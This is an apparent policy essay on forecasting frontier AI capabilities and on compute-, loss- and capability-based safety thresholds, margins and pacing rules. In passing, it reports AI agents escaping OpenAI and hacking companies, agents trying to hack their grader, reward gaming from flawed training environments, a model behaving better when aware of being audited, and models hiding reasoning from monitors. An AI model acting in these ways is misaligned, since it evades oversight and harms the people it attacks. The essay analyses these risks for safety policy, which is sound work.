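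The main difficulty with this explanation is that Anthropic was already gaining from reinforcement learning before the break. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, scored more than seven AECI points above its predecessor at the same pretraining loss. nostalgebraist could reply that Anthropic was not yet using reinforcement learning on a large scale, but nobody outside the company can check that without its training records.

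Alternatively, a single large gain may account for much of the apparent change in pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits the scores quite well. dprkay accepts METR's argument that a jump alone does not fit. The difference matters for forecasts because a jump adds a fixed number of points, while a steeper slope keeps adding more. It also affects how much credit AI deserves, because Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's gain to the work of human researchers.

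In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) explains OpenAI's loss without assuming any help from AI. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In spring 2026 it released a model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition together. Once the company had fixed its problems, it could apply all that research and its much larger supply of computing power in quick succession. gw does not claim to be certain of this, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

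The older data give this some support. OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the sevenfold increase partly reflects comparison with an unusually slow period. From GPT-3.5, at 0.99, to the model at 0.76, loss fell by an average of about 0.06 a year. The recent pace is nearly three times that, so catching up explains much of the break but perhaps not all of it, unless the catching up is still under way.

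Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, and the published losses may not correct for this. But that change came in 2024, so it could not by itself produce a break in 2026.

Some of these explanations could be true together. Reinforcement learning cannot explain the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, and Anthropic's speedup cannot be due to OpenAI's stalled pretraining. AI assistance could have contributed to both. Techkoll also reported that there was no matching break in the ECI, which is a further reason to doubt that one cause explains everything.

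The explanations also lead to different expectations for 2027. If OpenAI was catching up, its loss should soon fall more slowly. If Anthropic was late to reinforcement learning, its scores should keep rising in a straight line at the new rate. If AI is doing more and more of the research, progress should speed up further, and other companies with equally good agents should see the same speedup. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

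In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) of the research group Forethought describes a loop in which better models supply more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which produces better models. If people who doubt AI's role are right that it did not supply much extra labour, a given amount of research effort must have become more productive, unless hiring or computing power for experiments also grew faster. More productive research would also strengthen the loop. Davidson is still unsure whether progress would keep accelerating once AI does all the research, partly because a shortage of computing power could limit it.

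### Surprises in the other direction

Large upward surprises attract attention, but counting only those would make forecasts look worse than they are and make every error look like a reason for caution. The public index was much steadier in 2025 and early 2026 than those surprises suggest. The table starts from o3, which set a record of 147.1 in April 2025, and adds 14 points a year. It compares these projections with Epoch AI's scores for later record holders.

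| Model | Release | Score expected from the trend | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 151.4 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 153.7 | 150.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 155.3 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 156.2 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 158.4 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 159.4 | 158.6 |

Every model scored below the line, by about 1 to 3.5 points. This is an easier test than a real forecast, because Epoch AI estimated the rate of 14 points partly from these same models. Starting from o3 also makes later models look weaker if o3 was unusually strong for its date. But for almost a year, none of the best public models was surprisingly strong on this measure, even though progress was fast.

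A model can also do worse in a particular area than its general score suggests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 2.4 points below o3 on the ECI. At five points per doubling of time horizon, o3's 90 minutes implied about 64 minutes for Gemini, but METR measured 39 minutes for a later version of the model. Anyone relying on the index would have overestimated what the model could do unattended.

Benchmark scores can overstate how useful an AI system is. According to METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of recent agents' code changes that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark. A forecaster could have predicted the benchmark score perfectly and still have been wrong about how much usable work the agents would do.

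Human forecasters have also erred in both directions, though their best-documented recent errors are underestimates. Before GPT-4, professional forecasters predicted MMLU scores that were too low. By February 2026, some month-old predictions about software engineering looked much too conservative. In November, Davidson wrote that AI was speeding up AI research much more than he had expected, and that full automation of that research was closer than he had thought. With pretraining, people first overestimated progress. After GPT-5, it was reasonable to suspect that better pretraining brought smaller returns than before, but within about six months OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling faster than ever.

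Many important forecasts cannot be checked yet. In February 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa published a simple model that put 99% automation of AI research and development at around 2032. That date may look late given the acceleration since then, but it is too early to tell. Public admissions of error are also a biased sample, because forecasters usually have more reason to write about badly underestimating a new model than about a prediction that was roughly right.

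### What counts as a large jump

All these comparisons assume that a one-point gain represents the same amount of improvement anywhere on a scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability works this way. On a thermometer, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as the step from 20 to 30. A capability score can show that one model is better than another but not by how much, because nobody knows how the score relates to the ability people care about.

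The ECI assumes that the score on every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve as models improve. On this curve, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as about the same gain as a rise from 95% to 98%. Other curves can fit benchmark scores just as well. With the normal distribution's curve, the second gain is about a third smaller than the first. The same results could therefore look like steady progress on one scale and a slowdown on the other.

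Lewis thinks a bigger problem is that benchmark designers react to the models, writing tests hard enough to challenge the best current models but not so hard that every model fails. A change in the tests can then look like a change in the models, and the formula can separate the two only if its assumption about the curve is right. Lewis therefore doubts that the 2024 breaks in the ECI and in METR's time horizons confirm each other, since both could come from the same flaw in measurement.

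How fast AI appears to progress depends on the scale used to measure it. Time horizons roughly double at regular intervals while the ECI rises in a straight line, so progress looks explosive on one graph and steady on the other. Lewis regards them as essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. If every hour of time horizon represented the same amount of capability, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined. Loss isn't a fixed unit of capability either, and Lewis compares it to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence but not proportional to it.

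This objection is serious for any claim that progress has doubled. It also affects the claim that Mythos Preview was five months early, because a trend that is straight on one scale can curve on another. But it doesn't affect the order of events. Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that no earlier model had, regardless of the scale used. A government worried about such attacks needs to know when that happened and how long beforehand there were clear signs. Both can be measured in calendar time, which does have equal units.

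Some tests also become too easy for the strongest models, and these tests cannot reveal a large jump even if there is one. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks and reported that its estimates for 14 models had changed somewhat but mostly stayed within the earlier error ranges (METR, 2026). By May, Mythos Preview had reached the limit of what the new set could measure. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

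### How much warning there was

For hacking, the length of the warning depended on which sign people were watching. Models began to complete expert-level challenges about a year before Mythos Preview succeeded at most of them. The last part of the rise was faster. Opus 4.6, which completed half the steps of the simulated network attack on average, was released only two months before the announcement of a model that could finish it. A bank can improve its defences considerably in a year, but two months might only be enough to install overdue updates.

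In another case, the warning may have come after the event. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI that accelerates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then. METR published the review in November, almost four months later. Better forecasts would not have resolved the uncertainty, because the models already existed and the two organisations still interpreted the evidence differently.

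The length of the next warning depends on which trend continues. At the pace since February 2026, OpenAI would need about five or six months to get from a loss of 0.76 to the range where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities. At the earlier pace, it would need about three years. OpenAI presumably knows which pace is closer to its plans, but outsiders can't tell from the published curve.

So far, surprising abilities have arrived months, rather than years, earlier or later than expected from the trend. The abilities that worried people most had shown clear signs of improvement beforehand. This is evidence against treating models as completely unpredictable, but not against caution, because most institutions need more than a few months to prepare. The examples also come from areas people were already testing, so they can't be used to estimate how often dangerous abilities appear that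 nobody is testing for.

The most useful new data would be forecasts, with error ranges, that companies register before training for a fixed list of tasks. If companies published every forecast and result, including the unsurprising ones, outsiders could count how often models exceeded the range and by how much. Companies would also have to record when a model first showed an ability internally, since the public release date can make the warning look longer or shorter than it was. For multi-step tasks, AISI already reports how many steps a model completes and how many tokens it uses. Recording this for each new model would show whether a sudden success followed steady progress.

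We need different evidence to choose between the explanations for the recent breaks. Anthropic could release more of what METR saw, including its estimates of algorithmic progress, once the information no longer helped competitors. OpenAI could measure loss on more text. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, plans to track how much of the work of developing new models AI does in 2027, but this is hard to measure. METR (2026) noted in July that most benchmarks of AI research either have no human baseline or have one only for 8 or 40 hours of work. Many of the benchmark problems are also far simpler than frontier research. An experiment comparing researchers with and without AI would be more direct, but METR thinks it would be very difficult to get an accurate answer from one.

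## Policies that tie limits and margins to a forecast

Lawmakers and companies have had to write rules before anyone had a long record of capability forecasts. Many of these rules attach duties to a quantity that a developer can report, such as computing power, pretraining loss or a test score. Because the rules are meant to prevent harm, each relies on a forecast that models above the chosen level are more likely to be dangerous than those below it. Measurements available later in development are generally better guides to harm. A company can calculate computing power before a training run, but it learns the loss only during pretraining and most test scores only after post-training.

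### Computing power as a filter

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" (a risk of large-scale harm) if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10^26. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a company can estimate the total before training. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, took about 5.9 × 10^23 operations. The EU threshold is about 17 times that figure, and the American one is about 170 times.

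Such a threshold can be useful even if nothing special happens at 10^26. It separates a few large developers from thousands of universities and small firms before anyone has run a test. How accurate it needs to be depends on what the law requires of developers above it. SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, but it doesn't forbid anyone to train or release a model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law's aim as producing evidence for later policies, with companies designing their own practices and government bodies checking their claims. If the threshold catches a harmless model, the main burden on its developer is paperwork. A threshold for a licence or a ban would need to be much more accurate. Illinois has also chosen the lighter approach, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as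 built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Missing a dangerous model is a more serious error, and in December 2026 Anthropic gave a reason to expect it. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, in many cases far fewer. Some of them had advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning, so the totals are not low because post-training was left out. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a company that put no limit on its own pace might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one run.

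Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be exceptions that used more computation. He supposes that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that later methods cut the computation needed to a third. A new model of equal ability would then take 10^26 operations, exactly the American threshold. These are an outsider's guesses, but they suggest that the threshold still covers the strongest models and that another improvement of the same size would put equally capable new models below it.

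A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three, which is below the EU threshold as well. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for the threshold for large developers to be lowered to 10^25. At that rate of improvement, the change would offset about two years of progress.

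Legislators can allow for this in advance. The EU's compute threshold creates only a presumption, so a company can argue that its model doesn't pose the risk, and the European Commission can designate a model that used less compute. SB 53 makes its threshold part of the definition of a frontier model, but it also requires the state's technology department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. Those reviews will matter more if developers' duties grow. In November 2026 the Governor of California announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

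Another remedy is to apply the filter to companies instead of single training runs. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. A company's total computing power, or its research spending, should therefore remain a fair guide to who is at the frontier even after the size of a single run no longer is. But even a perfect filter determines only which companies have duties. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, even though OpenAI is certainly a large developer.

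The disclosure is a bigger problem for treaties that depend on inspecting computing clusters than for domestic laws. Domestic regulators can fall back on a company's own records, but inspectors looking for a secret project can find it only if it is large enough. backslashN worries that unmonitored clusters may soon be sufficient for dangerous models, or may already be. If so, a pause enforced through inspections could not last as long as its designers hoped.

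### A common limit on loss

Pachocki proposed that developers base limits on loss, partly because it accounts for better training methods. A company that learns to train the same model with a third of the computation still reaches the same loss and therefore the same limit. He also values loss because it summarises broad ability in one number and doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. A developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and a fall in loss may warn of abilities that nobody has thought to test.

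Under Pachocki's proposal, which Davidmanheim quotes in full, developers would agree on how to evaluate models in the next range of loss and how to challenge their safety cases (the arguments that a model is safe enough to use). They would have these norms ready by the time anyone first used such a model. They would also commit to a first limit, based on "perplexity and other measurements", with more limits to follow. No developer would cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning that a model writes out.

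He did not say where the first limit should be, though he expects transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 in November 2026. At the pace that Cotra and Denain measured for that year, OpenAI would get from there to 0.70 in about two and a half months. Any limit set with a margin above that range would therefore bind almost at once, and the companies would have to agree on it unusually quickly.

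They would also need a common unit. Suppose that one company's model has a loss of 0.90 per token, with an average of four characters per token, and a rival's has a loss of 0.72, with an average of three. The rival's loss is lower per token but higher per character (0.240 against 0.225), so the first company's model predicts that text better. When Davidmanheim complained about tokens, OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment wasn't hard and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal. The conversion is simple if both companies measure the same text. Choosing that text is harder, because each company now uses its own, and a text that both know about could end up in their training data.

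Kaplan has three objections to basing a limit on loss. The first is that loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds to a model's capabilities. A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Letting a model reason in writing doesn't lower its loss either, as overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) notes in its summary of Pachocki's essay. Loss therefore depends less on how hard testers try, but it also leaves out much of what users get from a reasoning model.

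Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. They could change how they reduce the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) at the end of training, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text drift away from that of the training data. The model might still be just as strong after reinforcement learning, and customers wouldn't complain because they don't pay for low loss. By contrast, a company that wanted to look weak on a capability index would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

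Loss can also mislead when nobody is gaming it. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that perplexity doesn't always favour the more accurate of two models, because it also depends on how confident they are. On a test with two possible answers to each question, a model that is right 80% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 80% has a loss of 0.50. A model that is right 85% of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 99% has a loss of 0.70, because its confident mistakes add so much to the total. Under a limit on loss, the more accurate model would appear further from danger.

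The forecasts offer some protection against gaming. Developers can predict loss closely enough that an auditor could question a company whose final run ended with a much higher loss than its own small runs implied. This would catch a trick used only in the final run. A company that used the same trick at every size would have a smooth but wrong curve, so the auditor would also need to see the training settings.

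The third objection concerns what would happen if everyone obeyed. Companies that could not lower their loss would put more effort into reinforcement learning on smaller base models, and might even move ordinary next-token training into that stage. Kaplan thinks this would be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, each a set of tasks with a way of scoring them, and a scoring mistake in one can teach a model to raise its score in ways nobody wanted.

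He supports this with an automated audit of four models that went through post-training together. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour.

| Model, from weakest base model to strongest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested and may have behaved better for the audit. The comparison also doesn't directly test his objection about the amount of reinforcement learning, because it varies the strength of the base model instead. Testing the objection would require training the same base model with light and heavy reinforcement learning and comparing the results.

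OpenAI fears the opposite danger, that stronger base models will do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Kaplan concedes this, and adds that Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked. But he argues that monitors will improve too, since companies can build them from the same base models. Neither company has shown which danger grows faster, and a limit on loss alone reduces one while probably increasing the other.

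### Loss as one measure among several

Much of this criticism applies to a limit based on loss alone, which Pachocki did not propose. Mowshowitz accepts that loss leaves out at least half of what matters and is hard to compare between companies, but he still finds it highly useful. He thinks that how loss changes within one company matters more at first than comparisons between companies. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who considers loss a natural quantity to track and limit. Another METR employee he quotes, posting personally as Tenobrus, thinks loss is a much better measure than computing power alone because so much recent progress comes from using computation more efficiently.

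Davidmanheim, otherwise a critic, thinks loss is harder to game than most alternatives as long as nobody deliberately sabotages it. A legal limit gives companies a reason to sabotage it by making their loss worse. They have little to gain from doing so when loss is only a published statistic with no penalty attached, so his defence works better for that use.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and track three other measures. According to 机器之心 and Faisal, these are a capability index measured after post-training, direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, including how often humans remain involved. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to having independent evaluators work inside their companies, where they would check the figures for models that outsiders can't reach. Anthropic has begun to publish some of the data. Its *Measurements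 for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

This set of measures covers reinforcement learning, and a company can't easily fake all of them. The main drawback is delay. Post-training scores are available only once the model exists, so a limit based on them can restrict how a company uses the model but can't stop the company from training it. The measures also vary in quality. Outsiders can't recalculate the AECI, since most of its benchmarks are internal to Anthropic, according to *Epoch AI*. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied so widely that the company and its auditors would have argued about whether a limit set at twice the old pace had been reached.

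Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, objects to every limit on the capabilities of trained models because research continues under the limit, and someone could steal the accumulated methods and use them all at once. The accumulated methods could also lead to surprises without any theft. If a company stops at a limit for a year while its methods improve at the usual rate, its next model may contain a year's progress in one step. Regulators should therefore raise a limit in small increments, as Pachocki's successive limits would allow, and test more often just after each increase.

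### Thresholds for capabilities

Most developers' safety frameworks start from dangerous capabilities. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risk without enough safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training build and use a biological weapon. One way to test for this ability is to have novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and compare how well they do.

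People who disagree about the future can accept such a rule because it requires costly safeguards only if the capability appears. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, makes this point about the commitments that 16 companies signed at the 2024 summit in Seoul. But it warns that the approach depends on accurate evaluations, and it does not think evaluations are on track to play the role people expect of them.

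The rule also requires forecasting, because developers test at intervals. A model that passes today may be fine-tuned, given new tools or followed by a stronger model before the next test, so developers need a safety margin.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories define levels of risk, mainly in terms of capabilities, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level their existing models have reached. They may give the estimate as a range or a probability distribution, with its assumptions and uncertainties. Between full assessments they run lighter tests at trigger points, which they can define by time, computing power or stage of development. They generally update their report on their most capable models at least every six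 months.

The Code requires signatories to apply an appropriate safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for improvements after the assessment, under-elicitation and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. A developer whose past assessments were poor should therefore keep a larger margin. The Code lets developers set the size of the margin, subject to review by the EU's AI Office.

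Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (revised September 2025) uses early-warning evaluations, each with an alert threshold set to give warning when a model might reach a critical capability before the next round of tests. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) requires safeguards before release for models at the "High" level, and during development as well for models at the "Critical" level. Automated tests give a first indication of a model's level, and experts then examine the model more closely.

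Anthropic now schedules its checks by the calendar instead of by the amount of progress. Its first policy, from 2023, called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better methods) and a buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase, which left a factor of 1.5 for surprises and later improvements. Version 3, from February 2026, relies on risk reports every three to six months. The calendar is simpler to follow, but the progress between reports now depends on the company's pace, so if that pace doubles, the margin has to cover twice as much growth.

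A margin also requires a test that can measure how close a model is to the trigger. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that companies justify releases partly by citing an upper limit on what a model can do, and warns that benchmarks are becoming unable to provide one. When a model gets nearly everything right, its developer knows it has passed the trigger but not by how much. One suggestion is to test models on unsolved problems. This would restore some of the tests' ability to measure stronger models, but OpenAI's models have been solving open mathematical problems since 2026, and mathematical skill is only loosely related to most of the harms in these frameworks.

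### How wide a margin should be

None of these documents gives a formula for the margin, but its parts are clear enough to add together. It needs to cover ordinary progress until the next test, a model stronger than the trend predicted, and later gains from better elicitation.

Anthropic's leading models improved by about 13.6 points a year on the AECI up to February 2026, or 3.4 points a quarter. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend, which is a reasonable first allowance for surprise. We can assume another 3 points for elicitation, since Claude 3.6 Sonnet scored 2.9 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the same pretraining loss. The margin for one quarter is 3.4 + 5.8 + 3.0 = 12.2 points.

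Suppose experts fear a capability that they expect to appear at a score of 190. With a margin of 12.2 points, safeguards would become compulsory at 177.8. Claude Opus 5.5, at 177.4, would not quite need them, but Fable 5.2, at 179.4, would. The table shows how the margin changes with the circumstances.

| Situation | Progress between tests | Surprise | Elicitation | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
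| Tests every three months | 3.4 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 12.2 |
| Tests every month | 1.1 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 9.9 |
| Tests every six months | 6.8 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 15.6 |
| Tests every three months, progress 1.9 times as fast | 6.5 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 15.3 |
| Tests every three months, parameters published | 3.4 | 5.8 | 10.5 | 19.7 |

The last row allows for further training by outsiders by using the full 10.5-point gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet at the same loss. Outsiders may not match Anthropic's own post-training, however.

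Testing monthly instead of quarterly reduces the margin by only 2.3 points, because surprises come with new models, however recently the developer tested the old one. A margin of 12.2 points covers about eleven months of progress at the old pace. At 1.9 times that pace, the wider margin of 15.3 points covers only about seven months, so a rule meant to give hospitals a year to prepare would need an even wider margin. The sudden breaks that nostalgebraist describes are a reason to plan for the faster rate whenever recent data are ambiguous.

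The allowance for surprise is the weakest part of the sum. Mythos Preview was the largest surprise in a record of about ten models, and the largest so far is not the largest possible. If the next model's error comes from the same process as the last ten, it has about a one-in-eleven chance of exceeding them all. A regulator who wants a smaller chance can calculate the allowance from the spread of past errors:

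margin = g·t + k·s + e

Here g is the yearly growth, t is the time between tests in years, s is the standard deviation of the developer's forecast errors, and e is the allowance for elicitation. The regulator chooses k based on how rare a surprise the margin should cover. If errors follow a normal distribution, a k of about 2.33 leaves a one-in-100 chance that a surprise exceeds its allowance.

With quarterly tests and 3 points for elicitation, a developer whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 needs a margin of 11.1 points. If the standard deviation is 4, the margin is 15.7, so the less predictable developer has to introduce safeguards 4.7 points earlier, or about four months at the old pace. A short record also increases the margin. If the first developer has only four past errors from which to estimate its standard deviation of 2, using the more conservative t distribution raises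 k to 3.75 and the margin to 13.9.

Under this rule, the less predictable a model's capabilities are, the larger the margin must be. If two companies expect the same score from their next models, the one whose forecasts are less accurate has to act sooner. Accepting this requires only a limit on how often a model may pass the trigger without safeguards, not maximin or a special dislike of unknown odds. A company can also narrow its margin by forecasting better, which gives it a commercial reason to register its forecasts and publish the results.

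The regulator still has to judge whether a limit of one in 100 is strict enough, weighing how bad the harm would be against how much users lose when safeguards start early. Adding the full allowances together is cautious, since a large surprise and a large elicitation gain will not always coincide. Some gains from better post-training may already be part of the trend, in which case the sum counts them twice.

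Regulators also have to choose the scale. Epoch AI once reported progress on its index as about 0.6 units a year, or 0.15 units a quarter, compared with 3.4 points a quarter on the AECI's scale. A law that required only "a margin of 12 points" could become meaningless if the index's producers rescaled it.

For a specific harm, a test of the relevant skill, if one exists, is a better trigger than a general index. Suppose a rule had required safeguards once a model completed half the steps on average in AISI's simulated attack on a company network. The rule would have applied to Opus 4.6, two months before Anthropic announced a model that could complete the attack. A threshold at a quarter of the steps would have given more time, but would also have restricted models that were further from doing harm.

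If forecasts are inaccurate enough, the margin no longer distinguishes between models. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the formula gives a margin of 29.7 and a trigger of 160.3, which every Claude model from Fable 5 onwards has passed. Safeguards would be compulsory for all of them, regardless of the next forecast. The formula gives no margin for an ability that nobody has thought to test, because there are no past errors from which to calculate a standard deviation.

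## Policies that do not depend on forecasting capabilities

A government that has no past errors from which to set a safety margin can still find out what a model does before much depends on it, or slow the development of new models. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) calls the ability to track and forecast danger "risk evaluation" and the ability to hold development back when safety requires it "capability restraint". People who are bad at risk evaluation depend more on capability restraint.

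Such policies have downsides even if the next model turns out much as expected. As with option value, their worth depends on what people learn from them and which choices they keep open.

### Testing before release and before internal use

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined a law that would require frontier companies to assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would also test the models. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports all of this, although his research group, the AI Futures Project, wants a much stronger slowdown.

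Testing a finished model gives developers evidence to use instead of a forecast, at least for the abilities tested. Developers who test before release can also still decide not to release the model, which matters most if they plan to publish its parameters. If the tests reveal nothing unexpected, the developers lose some weeks of sales and their customers wait longer.

Events in 2026 strengthened the case for testing before internal use as well. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) recounts that AI agents began breaking loose within OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and started hacking other companies in July. Testing only before public release could have missed all of this. But testing is also risky. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that the agents in the best-known of these incidents, an attack on Hugging Face, also tried to hack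 the "grader" that evaluated their performance. Testers therefore have to isolate a strong model about as carefully as its developer does.

Each week of testing burdens a company more before internal use than before release, because its own staff have to work without their best tool. Testing before internal use may also give companies a reason to learn less about their models. Westover (2026) warns in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that rules for blocking dangerous models discourage companies from running models on tasks where they might behave badly, such as hacking tests. A law can reduce this problem by specifying the tests instead of letting companies choose them.

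### Restricted release

Testers cannot try everything that users will. Releasing a model to a small group first lets a developer learn from real use while it can still withdraw the model.

If one user in 10,000 would stumble on a particular dangerous use, a group of 500 has only a 5% chance of including such a person, while a group of 20,000 has an 86% chance. A single small trial is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, and a developer learns more by enlarging the group in steps. The choice of people also matters, because banks and software firms may find many security flaws but are unlikely to discover what the model would do for a novice who wants to grow a virus.

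Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 and began Project Glasswing, which Yudkowsky and his co-authors describe as an attempt to prevent a cybersecurity crisis. For this to work, Anthropic had to notice the model's hacking ability in time, but nobody had to forecast it. By the end of November, the company had paused the general release of all new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). According to Parekh (2026, *AI*), the pause will last until the company's misuse filters improve.

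If no surprise comes, the people outside the group have gone without a useful model for nothing. Restricting access for a long time also leaves the public with an outdated idea of what AI can do, which Westover thinks could create a false sense of security.

### Evaluators inside companies

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and asked governments to require the same of its rivals. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. METR's study of Anthropic's rate of progress is an early example of what such access can produce.

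Evaluators of this kind can learn things that testing a finished model would not reveal, such as what staff expected before a training run and how far the result differed. This would provide the record of forecast errors needed to set safety margins. If there are no surprises, the company has used some staff time and accepted a risk of leaks, and the public has better evidence that the company's forecasts can be trusted.

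An evaluator who finds a problem can't necessarily stop anything. Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders also had to take much of METR's result on trust. Evaluators would be more independent under a law than under a voluntary arrangement that the company could end.

### Waiting periods

Amodei also proposed what he calls a speed limit. After a company trains a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", it would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding, while allowing ordinary uses of AI in research.

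Anthropic adopted a shorter version on its own. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei calls the wait an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen it.

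The table shows estimates of how much such waits would delay several milestones. The first two columns of results come from Lifland, and the last comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
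| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Both sets of estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also describes his figures as highly uncertain. Still, one reason to expect modest delays is that research continues with the previous model. Suppose the newest model makes research twice as fast and the previous one makes it 1.9 times as fast. In a 60-day wait, the company does the equivalent of 114 days of unaided research instead of 120, a loss it could make up in three days with the newest model. The loss grows if each model is much better at research than the last.

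In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) found Anthropic's plan inadequate even on a generous estimate. He assumed six more generations of models before humans lose control and no progress during the waits, which gives 6 × 14 = 84 days of waiting. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not provide that much time.

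The time might be more valuable for what safety researchers can learn by studying the new model before it helps build its successor. Anthropic's 14 days give them far less time for this than Amodei's 60 to 90 would.

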